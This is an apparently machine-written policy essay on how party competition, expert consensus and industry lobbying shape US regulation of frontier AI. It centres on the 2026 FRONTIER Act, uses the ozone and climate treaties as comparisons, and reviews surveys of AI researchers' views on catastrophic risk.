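# Party competition, expert consensus and the regulation of frontier AI

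## The question and how AI rules are made in the United States

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House. The bill would set federal safety rules for developers of the most capable AI systems and stop states from adding their own rules on the same subjects. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill to leave stricter state laws in force, but Obernolte has not yet signed on to the changes, according to Politico reporting summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026).

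More than one explanation fits this episode. A party that has just won a large majority needs fewer votes from the other side, so it can concede less. But Trahan's new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people). Those duties may reflect warnings about the pace of AI development, which had been growing louder in the same months. The industry also has a stake, since the clause Trahan is softening was the closest thing in the House to the single national standard that technology companies wanted. The general question is how far party rivalry, agreement among technical experts, and the industry's money and lobbying each determine the rules for the most capable AI.

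### Frontier AI, party competition and consensus

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the frontier moves, a legislature that wants to regulate it needs a measurable proxy for capability, usually the computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue, or both. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion). It puts heavier duties on developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years. These proxies are rough, since a developer that achieved the same capability with less computation would fall below the training threshold. The summary lists a Commerce Department official's power to raise the thresholds, but no power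 to lower them.

Party competition, the rivalry between parties for votes and office, gives each party a reason to take positions that set it apart from the other. Republicans, who have led both houses of Congress for the past two years, mostly supported innovation over safeguards, and Democrats intend to change that, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). But if most voters on both sides want the same thing, competition may lead both parties to offer it. Parties can also be divided internally. According to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Democrats agree on the need for guardrails but differ over licensing, federal charters for AI firms, liability and taxation.

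Technical consensus is broad agreement among people with relevant technical knowledge. The term is ambiguous because people can agree that a risk exists but disagree about how probable it is, or agree on both but disagree about what to do. Many prominent people accept that developers could build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability, and lose control of it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the companies' project is comparable to Russian roulette. There is less evidence on probability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has put the chance of AI's future going very badly at one in four, but this is one person's estimate of a loosely described outcome. Proposed remedies in Congress range from mandatory incident reports, to a "kill switch" that would let companies stop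 their own systems, to a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligence.

Agreement that a risk exists may persuade a legislator to act, but it leaves most of the remedy undecided. Two experts who both accept Amodei's one-in-four estimate could still want different laws, one a yearly audit and the other a ban, because they disagree about whether audits catch anything, what a ban would cost, or whether other countries would follow. Some of those disagreements are not technical. People who are far apart on probability can also support the same modest measure, since an incident report costs little and might help settle who was right. Something like this may already be happening. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, named disclosure, transparency and outside audits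 as measures that draw support from both the large developers and safety advocates.

Legislation is durable if it stays in force, officials enforce it, and it keeps its main duties after control of government changes hands. Staying on the books is not enough, because an unsympathetic administration can leave a law unenforced, and a later legislature can remove its duties but keep its title. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan argued, in a June op-ed accompanying an earlier draft of their legislation, that AI policy will last only if both parties write it. The July bill kept to that principle, with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The November rewrite is somewhat harder to reconcile with it.

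### The instruments, and who can undo them

A new president, acting alone, can revoke an executive order at once, and can close or rename an office that a department set up on its own authority. Repealing a binding agency regulation takes a formal process. The president cannot repeal federal statutes or state laws.

A federal statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes again over the president's veto. Repealing a statute requires another statute, so the obstacles that make one hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. But the president appoints the officials who enforce the law, and they can weaken it by enforcing it slowly or narrowly.

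An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it needs no vote. It can direct how agencies use the powers and money they already have, but it cannot give them powers that no statute or constitutional provision supplies. In December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an order telling agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to use some federal broadband money as leverage (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that an executive order cannot block states. The White House seems to have accepted at least part of his objection, because in March 2026 it published a framework asking Congress to override state AI laws by statute (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026).

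Agency action is what federal departments do with their powers. Some of it is binding regulation. To make a rule, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final version, and it generally has to repeat those steps to repeal the rule. Much of agency action is softer, such as guidance, testing programs and new offices. The Biden administration launched the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department without formal authorization from Congress, and in June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. MeriTalk reported that Obernolte told a policy conference the center has continued the institute's inventory of testing and evaluation methods. So a program can survive a change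 of president without a statute, but only while the new administration finds it useful.

State legislatures and governors make state laws, which can bind a company that does business in the state even if its headquarters are elsewhere. A federal administration that opposes a state law can sue or put conditions on federal money. The surer way to remove the law is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. For a subject as broad as AI development, that in practice means persuading Congress to pass a statute.

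How much state law a preemption clause displaces depends on its wording. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state laws of general application, laws protecting minors or rules about how people use AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released an outline on November 19 that replaces this with floor preemption, a federal minimum that displaces weaker state laws and allows stricter ones.

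Suppose the federal act requires an audit every year and a state wants one every six months. The July clause would stop the state from imposing its schedule, but a federal floor would allow it. With a floor, a developer selling one model nationwide might well end up following the strictest state's rules everywhere. The industry wants preemption mainly for uniformity, which a floor would do little to provide.

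### The votes in the next Congress

The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. The November election gave Democrats 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting the independents who caucus with them. CBS News projects in *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset* that they will have 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173. The two remaining House seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on December 12, and Republicans are favored in both, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*.

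A majority of the full House is 218 votes. In the Senate, a minority can prolong debate on most bills indefinitely (the filibuster) unless 60 senators vote to end it. Congress can override a presidential veto with two-thirds of the votes in each house. The figures below assume that every seat is filled, every member votes and no Democrat defects.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
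|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | up to 30 |

The last figure falls to 29 if Democrats win one of the Louisiana seats and to 28 if they win both. For each Democratic senator who defects, the bill needs one more Republican vote, whereas in the House Democrats can lose 42 of their own members and still pass a bill.

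Trump's signature therefore reduces the number of Republican votes a bill needs by seven in the Senate and about thirty in the House. A bill he will sign needs four Republicans in all of Congress, while one he vetoes needs as many as 41. Trahan can get a revised FRONTIER Act through the House without Obernolte, but it can't become law without either Trump's consent or the votes of many of Obernolte's Republican colleagues. Obernolte made the Senate part of this argument earlier in the year, when Republicans still controlled both houses. He told the same policy conference that anything substantive needs 60 votes in the Senate and so has to be bipartisan.

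Budget reconciliation gets around the filibuster by letting the Senate pass provisions by simple majority, but the chamber's Byrd rule restricts which provisions qualify, as MundoNow explains in *Los demócratas tendrán 56 escaños en el Senado* (2026). A tax on data centers might qualify. A duty to publish a safety plan probably would not, because it hardly affects the budget. Democrats could also abolish the filibuster for legislation, which the progressive group Indivisible has urged them to do on the first day of the session, according to Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era* (2026). The president could still veto a bill passed either way. A third option is to attach AI provisions to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defense authorization, so that the president could not veto them without also rejecting the rest of the bill. The National Law Review also suggests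 that Republicans may resist less after their poor election. Public opinion gives them some reason to reconsider, since 66% of registered voters in an October survey wanted more AI regulation.

### Four stages at which an influence can act

A rule has to get onto the agenda, be written, pass, and then stay in force. Different people have the most power at each stage, so an influence that is strong at one stage may be weak at the next.

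The election's most immediate effect is on the agenda. The speaker largely decides which bills reach the House floor, and the majority leader does much the same in the Senate. Committee chairs choose which bills get hearings and can issue subpoenas without the minority's consent (FOX 5 DC, *What does it actually mean to flip Congress?*, 2026). Leaders can stall even bills with support in both parties. Saxena found that the House Science Committee approved eleven bills in July 2026 that together contained most of the AI package Obernolte and Trahan had drafted, but that none had reached the floor by mid-September.

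Fewer people decide the content of a rule. The July FRONTIER Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Technical experts and AI companies' staff probably have their best chance of influencing details like these thresholds, because few voters will ever hear of them and few legislators have the background to argue about them. But preemption is also part of the content, and that clause changed within weeks of an election.

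Whether a bill passes depends on the vote count, so what matters is who can persuade the fourth Republican senator, or the president. After passage, a law can still be challenged in court, go unenforced, be amended by a later majority or, if it is a state law, be preempted by Congress. Expert warnings might be the main reason Congress holds any hearings on AI and still have almost no effect on whether a statute lasts ten years.

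### Rules in force in December 2026

No federal statute yet sets safety duties specifically for frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse on January 3 unless Congress passes it first. The existing federal measures are voluntary in form. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers for early access to their models, and Trump and six technology chief executives signed an accord on safety audits in September. The binding American rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier safety law, which requires large developers to publish plans for severe risks and report serious incidents. California's law took effect first, in January 2026. Developers that offer their models in Europe also have duties under the European Union's AI Act, whose provisions on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

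## What theories of regulation predict, tested on ozone and climate

The oldest American frontier safety law has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to show what makes such a law last. Political scientists and economists have used the longer regulatory histories of other technologies to build theories about who gets the rules they want, and each theory yields testable predictions about AI.

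### Parties

Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, used the term "issue ownership" to describe how voters tend to see each party as good at handling particular problems. His theory assumes that people vote partly on whichever problems are on their minds. A campaign can't do much to change its party's reputation in a few months, but it can try to change which problems voters think about. The theory therefore predicts that candidates will talk mostly about the problems their party owns. Petrocik tested this on the presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, using news reports and voters' accounts of the country's important problems. He found that candidates did stress different problems, and that voters' concerns helped predict their votes even after he controlled for the usual predictors.

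Some of these reputations strongly favor one party. *Issue Ownership and Representation* (Egan, 2006) reproduces a 2002 poll in which 70% of independents trusted Democrats more on the environment and 70% trusted Republicans more on terrorism. The split was 56 to 44 on corporate financial fraud, which had just become a national story. AI is also new, and either party could come to own it. *Governing Party Issue Ownership and How Citizens Assess Conditions* (Warner) lists health care, education and the safety net among the Democrats' issues, and defense and crime among the Republicans'. A chatbot that harms a patient would fall under the Democrats' issues, and a model that helps a terrorist under the Republicans'. The theory predicts that each party will describe AI as part of an issue it already owns and write its bills accordingly.

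Egan adds that because voters trust the owning party, its legislators can respond less to public opinion on that issue. If Democrats came to own AI, they might be freer to write rules that voters hadn't asked for. Those rules wouldn't necessarily be good, since Egan (2013), in *Partisan Priorities*, found that parties spend more effort on the issues they own without performing better on them. The electoral reward for owning an issue may also be smaller than it was in the period Petrocik studied. In an experiment in *The Limits of Issue Ownership in a Polarized Era*, drawing attention to an issue changed the voting intentions of pure independents but not those of partisans.

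Ownership takes decades to build, and a new issue has to become partisan first. Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, proposed that politicians move first. Voters then notice that the parties differ, come to like or dislike them for it, and finally sort themselves between them. To study this process for racial desegregation, they used recorded roll-call votes to score every member of Congress from 1945 to 1980. Republicans began the period as the more liberal party on race and ended it as the less liberal one. The parties' voting began to shift after the 1958 elections, but most voters noticed only around 1964. In 1960, about 56% of survey respondents still saw no difference between the parties on fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing.

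Carmines and Stimson's theory implies that if AI divides the parties, members of Congress will split along party lines before voters do. If the public split while legislators were still voting together, that would count against the theory. The theory doesn't imply that AI will divide the parties, since Carmines and Stimson also pointed out that most issues never do.

### Experts

In *Introduction*, which opened a journal issue on expert influence, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. These experts gain influence when officials are uncertain. An official who doesn't understand a problem may not know where the country's interests lie, or even which policy would be popular. Officials often admit this and ask for help only after a crisis.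 The experts then describe the problem in a way that rules out some remedies, and a few of them take government jobs, where their views can outlast the crisis. If the same network advises several governments, those governments' policies should converge.

Haas himself limited the theory, noting that officials sometimes consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame. A study of postwar economic planning in the same journal issue found that expert agreement prevailed only on matters far from political conflict. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that most later research looks narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Researchers are probably more likely to pick cases in which the experts mattered, so these studies can't show how often experts fail to influence policy.

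By Haas's definition, AI researchers who agree that a risk exists but want different remedies are closer to an ordinary profession than to an epistemic community. Smaller groups of these researchers, such as those who want outside audits, might qualify as epistemic communities.

### Industry

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit, which later writers call regulatory capture. He reasoned that a handful of firms may each gain or lose millions from a rule, so they organize, while several million customers each lose a few dollars and do nothing. He tested the theory partly on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, and to set lower limits where trucks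 were a greater competitive threat to railroads.

In Stigler's account, one benefit firms want from regulation is protection from new competitors. This fits the July draft of the FRONTIER Act poorly, because the draft put its heaviest duties on the largest developers and spared small ones. Preemption is a better candidate for capture, because the large developers wanted it.

James Q. Wilson thought regulatory capture was only one possibility. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people or many. Capture is most likely when many people bear the costs and a few benefit, which he called client politics. When a few bear the costs and many benefit, as with car safety standards, the firms have a strong reason to fight and the public has little reason to organize. Such laws still pass when a "policy entrepreneur", perhaps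 a senator or an activist, uses a scandal to rouse people. When both costs and benefits are concentrated, organized groups fight each other, and when both are widespread, ordinary majority politics decides the outcome. Frontier AI safety rules mostly resemble car safety standards, because a few developers bear the costs and everyone else is supposed to be safer. Wilson's scheme implies that such rules will also run into trouble after they pass, because the entrepreneur moves on while the firms still have a reason to oppose them.

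Pepper Culpepper argued that public attention determines how much influence business has over regulation. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied the rules for corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. When few voters were watching, managers usually got the rules they wanted, because politicians relied on them for expertise and had nothing to gain by opposing them. Managers did worse on executive pay, which angered voters. A large lobbying budget should therefore have the most effect on issues that few voters follow.

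### Pivotal voters

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) gives parties as organizations almost no role. If all 100 senators are ranked from most to least in favor of regulating AI, the pivotal senator is the 60th, or the 67th if the president vetoes the bill. The bill can't pass without that senator's vote, so it fails if that senator prefers existing policy, even if every senator ranked above supports it. Krehbiel concluded that successful bills will usually have large bipartisan majorities, and that an election changes policy only when it changes who is pivotal.

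For AI, "existing policy" includes the state laws. A Republican senator who would prefer no rules to a federal rule might still prefer one federal rule to three state ones. Every strict state law therefore makes a bargain over preemption more attractive to that senator. A federal floor would be much less attractive, because it would leave stricter state laws in place.

### What each theory predicts for AI

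| Theory | Who votes together | If party control changes | Across states and countries | When public attention rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue ownership and issue evolution | Members of the same party, more so each year | The content of rules changes | Rules differ with the party in power | The parties separate, then their voters do |
| Epistemic communities | Members of both parties who take the same advice | Content stays about the same | Rules converge on what experts recommend | After a shock, officials turn to experts |
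| Capture and quiet politics | Members of both parties, on the industry's side | Content stays about the same | Rules converge on what firms find convenient | The industry loses ground |
| Wilson's grid (a few pay, many gain) | Whoever a policy entrepreneur can recruit | Less important than losing the entrepreneur | Rules appear where an entrepreneur does | Laws pass, and weaken once attention fades |
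| Pivotal voters | Large majorities from both parties, if anything passes | Nothing changes unless the pivotal members do | Rules differ with voting procedures | Nothing changes unless pivotal members change their minds |

A bipartisan vote on an AI bill is weak evidence for any of these theories, because experts, lobbyists and the filibuster can all produce one. Similar laws in two states are hardly better evidence, since developers who want uniformity would lobby for the same laws that a network of experts would recommend. The theories are easier to tell apart when party control or public attention changes.

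### Ozone: the experts' best case

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from the radiation that causes skin cancer. Industry campaigned to discredit the idea, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007), a comparison of the ozone and climate treaties. A senior executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that no concrete evidence supported the idea. But American consumers heeded the warning and soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most sprays.

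Policy stalled after Ronald Reagan, a Republican, won the presidency. In 1982 some members of the US delegation to the international talks said that, given what they had since learned, they would not have banned the sprays. A year later the same administration was asking other countries to adopt the American ban. Sunstein connects this reversal to William Ruckelshaus replacing Anne Gorsuch as head of the EPA. The change of party may well have slowed ozone policy, but a change of agency head within one party appears to have mattered about as much.

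In 1985 researchers reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957, and the next year an international scientific assessment concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses. The Senate voted 80–2 in 1987 to ask President Reagan for aggressive action. That September, negotiators in Montreal agreed to halve CFC use by the late 1990s, a compromise between an American proposal for 95% cuts and a European one for a freeze. The Senate approved the treaty 83–0 in March 1988 after two minutes of debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*. In 1990 Congress wrote the treaty's obligations into a title of the Clean Air Act. The Congressional Research Service credits that title with reducing American production and consumption of several of the chemicals.

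Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gave the main credit for the CFC rules to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who affected both when the rules came and how strict they were. He argued that the network mattered most by influencing the US government and DuPont, because their decisions changed the choices open to everyone else.

Sunstein gave more weight to costs and benefits. The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, or $1,373 billion if no other country joined. Most of the benefits came from a projection of more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165. Sunstein concedes that the numbers are open to question and that the EPA may have wanted a flattering result. The President's Council of Economic Advisers reached a similar conclusion, which settled a dispute inside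 the administration. But the State Department had set out principles for a treaty in November 1986, and the Senate had already asked for deep cuts. The cost-benefit analysis therefore seems to have been more important in protecting an ambitious position from internal critics than in creating it.

These explanations overlap, since the scientists supplied the estimate of deaths from which the economists calculated the benefits. The European case distinguishes them, because Britain, France and Italy argued for waiting even though their governments could read the same research. Sunstein links Britain's position to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company that was one of the world's largest CFC producers. By 1990 the Europeans wanted a complete phase-out. The evidence was stronger by then, but ICI had also seen a market in substitutes. Haas's prediction of convergence came true late,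 and industry influence could also explain it.

When the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, substitutes largely existed for spray cans but not for refrigeration, as *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) shows. DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the program only in 1986, the year it endorsed international limits. In 1987 it had good prospects but no finished product, and in 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, the leading replacement for refrigerators, before 1993. DuPont spent over $30 million on the program in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, so the treaty helped to bring about the substitutes that are often said to have made it easy.

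Falkner also shows that firms had considerable influence over the content of the rules after they stopped opposing them. Governments never seriously considered doing the research themselves, so they depended on producers to tell them what was feasible. The 1987 treaty did not cover HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs, and DuPont expanded production of them. ICI focused more on HFCs, which contain no chlorine. By the early 1990s, most European governments wanted strict limits on HCFCs and the United States was more reluctant, nearly a reversal of their earlier roles. Each side's position followed the product strategy of its leading company. The evidence for expert influence on ozone policy is strongest at the agenda-setting stage, while firms had considerable power over the details.

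### Climate: agreement without a settlement

Climate policy began with little party conflict. Under a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, the United States became the first industrialized country to ratify the 1992 climate convention. But American negotiators had made sure that the convention contained no binding limits on emissions. In 1997, as countries negotiated binding limits, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy. The Kyoto Protocol, completed that December, exempted developing countries, and the Senate never voted on it.

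The 95–0 vote is evidence against the view that partisanship alone explains the failure of climate policy. Both parties objected to the cost. Sunstein reports that prominent analyses put Kyoto's cost to the United States far above its benefit to the country, and he thinks this would have discouraged a president of either party. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer replying to Sunstein, objected that the comparison between ozone and climate underestimates how many more activities cause climate change and how much wider the range of necessary measures is. That seems right, and it helps explain the difference in costs, since a few chemical companies could replace CFCs while nearly every business burned fossil fuel.

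The parties' voters separated later. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 with a computer analysis of news coverage to study the effect of party cues, which are signals of where a party or its leaders stand. Skepticism about climate science rose among Republicans after cues from politicians, especially after Democrats spoke up for the science. According to Big Think's summary, changes in opinion did not predict later changes in the cues. Carmines and Stimson described the same order, in which leaders move first and voters follow, but here voters also moved away from the other party's leaders as well as toward their own.

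Expert agreement doesn't explain why this happened to climate, because scientists also agree on other things that conservatives doubt. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate skepticism among conservatives but was unrelated to their doubts about evolution. Conservatives who paid attention to politics learned from it that their side doubted global warming. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) suggests that this happened because people rely most on party cues when they can't understand the science, as most voters can't with climate science. AI research is at least as hard for them to follow.

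The parties were completely divided by the time Congress passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which relied mainly on subsidies and tax credits for clean energy. It passed the Senate 51–50 and the House 220–207 through budget reconciliation, with no Republican votes. In July 2025 a Republican Congress used the same procedure to undo much of it. The new law ended the tax credits for electric cars within months and put early deadlines on those for wind and solar power. It kept credits for nuclear power, battery storage and carbon capture, but with new restrictions. Krehbiel's theory fits both votes, because each time one party held the presidency and both houses, and reconciliation removed the need for 60 votes to end a Senate filibuster.

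### Costs, cues and a vote in 2022

Besides the science, ozone and climate differed in at least two ways. Limits on CFCs cost industry little and were likely to open a new market for some firms, while Kyoto threatened much of the economy. The ozone treaty also reached the Senate before party leaders had taken opposing sides on it. These differences are hard to separate, because an expensive rule gives companies a reason to lobby, and their lobbying may lead party leaders to take sides.

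In September 2022 the Senate voted 69–27 to approve an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that required countries to phase down HFCs. These chemicals had replaced the ones that damaged the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *US ratifies global phase out of HFCs* attributed the result to broad bipartisan support. Twenty-one Republicans voted yes, six weeks after every Republican senator had voted against the Inflation Reduction Act. American chemical and equipment manufacturers wanted the amendment because they already made the next generation of refrigerants. The vote is some evidence that industry support could still bring in Republican votes on climate policy. But 27 senators opposed the amendment, and none had opposed the original treaty in 1988. Partisanship probably explains some of that difference. The comparison is imperfect because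 a 2020 statute already required the United States to phase down HFCs, and the amendment added little to the domestic cost.

The ozone and climate cases also suggest that countries don't have a fixed attitude to risk. Americans were more cautious about ozone and Europeans about climate, and in both cases greater caution coincided with lower perceived costs at home.

### What makes laws last

Party-line laws such as the 2022 act are less typical than the news suggests. James Curry and Frances Lee, in *Non-Party Government* (2019), examined the votes on every federal law from 1973 to 2016. New laws, including landmark ones, had nearly as much bipartisan support at the end of the period as in the 1970s, even though the parties had become far more cohesive. Curry and Lee also tracked the priorities that majority parties announced from 1985 onward. Recent majorities failed to achieve theirs somewhat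 more often than earlier ones. When they succeeded, they usually had the support of most of the minority party in at least one house and the endorsement of one or more of that party's top leaders.

Curry and Lee's voting data support Krehbiel's prediction about large majorities, but they cover only bills that became law, so they don't show how likely any particular bill is to pass. A bipartisan AI bill may still die in committee, as most bills do.

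The evidence on whether bipartisan laws last longer is mixed. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, found that Congress tended to amend major laws sooner if they had passed under divided government. One plausible reason is that a compromise leaves both sides with something they still want. But an amendment can strengthen a law, as later changes strengthened the ozone treaty, so the time until a law is amended is only a loose measure of its durability. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, came closer to measuring survival. It tracked every federal domestic program that began between 1971 and 2003 and found that later changes in the partisan makeup of Congress strongly affected a program's size and chances of survival.

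Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) compares what happened to major reforms after Congress adopted them. It argues that their survival depended less on the vote on passage than on whether people had rearranged their affairs around the new rules. Airline deregulation lasted because new carriers entered, existing ones rebuilt their routes, and Congress abolished the agency that set fares. The 1986 tax reform had broad support from both parties, but no organized group depended on a simpler tax code, and Congress soon began adding new exceptions. A 1988 expansion of Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, also passed by large bipartisan margins, but Congress repealed it a year later after older people objected to paying for it.

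The Inflation Reduction Act is a hard test for Patashnik's argument, because its subsidies had drawn factories to many Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy credits, but most of them later voted for cuts to those credits. The investments may have helped save some of the credits, but three years was perhaps too short for companies to come to depend on the rest.

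Obernolte and Trahan's claim that AI policy will last only if both parties write it is therefore partly right. Support from both parties lowers the risk that the next majority will want revenge, but it didn't prevent the repeal of the Medicare expansion. Patashnik's reasoning suggests that a frontier safety law would be more likely to last if someone powerful stood to lose from its repeal. Audit firms might, but they would be a small industry for years. A preemptive federal law could also give developers a reason to defend it, since repeal would revive the states' power to regulate them. If the law set only a federal floor, they would have much less reason to defend it, because stricter state laws would apply either way. Trahan's rewrite might therefore produce stronger rules but leave them with less powerful support.

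### Where AI fits neither case

People still had refrigerators after the CFC ban because other chemicals replaced CFCs, and DuPont could expect to sell these safer substitutes to the same customers. Frontier AI has no such substitute, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. For example, a model that can find flaws in software can help to repair the software or attack it. An AI developer that gives up a dangerous ability may therefore have a worse product to sell.

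Ozone loss was also easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe. Scientists could report a 40% loss over Antarctica, and the EPA could turn projected losses into cancer deaths and then into dollars. No such series of measurements exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. An official who repeated the EPA's calculation for AI, starting from an estimate like Amodei's one in four, could get almost any answer by changing the probability. Haas expected uncertain officials to turn to experts, but this works only if the experts are less uncertain than the officials.

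Many of the relevant experts work for the companies that the rules would bind. Haas distinguished an epistemic community from an interest group by its members' willingness to withdraw from the debate if the evidence turned against them. It is difficult to judge whether someone who warns about a technology and owns shares in a company that develops it would withdraw. They might be speaking against their own financial interest, or asking for rules that competitors would find harder to meet.

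The cost of regulating AI depends on the rule. Publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents would cost a large developer very little, less relative to its revenue than the CFC phase-out cost DuPont. A cap on training computation, or Sanders's ban on superintelligence, would threaten the developer's core business, as Kyoto threatened the coal companies. If the politics of ozone and climate differed mainly because of cost, the same legislators could vote together on disclosure and split by party on limits. But an early fight over limits could give voters party cues that they would then apply to every AI bill, including disclosure bills.

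## What surveys show AI experts agree and disagree about

Haas expected experts to have most influence when they agree and officials are uncertain. It is hard to say whether AI experts agree, partly because researchers have asked different people different questions. Some surveyed the scientists who build AI systems, and others surveyed specialists in AI risk, national security officials or foreign policy scholars. Agreement is easier to judge by considering separately whether the risks exist, how likely they are and what to do about them.

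### Whether the risks are serious

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what the team behind it, at University College London (UCL), believes is the largest survey of AI researchers. The team listed everyone who had posted an AI paper to a large online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, emailed a random 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024, and analyzed 4,260 responses. The list included scientists in other fields who only apply AI tools, and more than three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organizations. Only about 8% of the people invited started the survey, so the respondents may be unrepresentative in ways that are hard to check.

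These researchers were mostly optimistic. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. But someone can expect more good than harm and still see a serious danger. In a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey on catastrophic AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". The two figures total 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person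 can consistently think that a risk deserves study and that other people exaggerate it, but this overlap means that the 77% includes many people who wouldn't call themselves alarmed.

Governments have also sponsored a synthesis of the evidence, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It covers threats ranging from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control, and it notes that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. The report deliberately recommends no policies, so a legislator could cite it to get AI risk onto the agenda but would find little in it to help choose between requiring audits and imposing a ban.

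### How likely a catastrophe is

For several years the best-known estimates came from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Grace and colleagues published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey covered 2,778 researchers who had published at major conferences or in major journals. In answer to one question, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

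O'Donovan and colleagues criticize this framing for treating researchers as though their work gave them special knowledge of the future. They also object that a single probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are, and they point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. The objection about forecasting seems right, since someone can know how to train a model without knowing how governments or criminals will use it. Answers also changed with the wording of the question, which is further evidence that many respondents had no settled number in mind. The survey is now mostly of historical interest because it came before the systems that legislators are trying to regulate.

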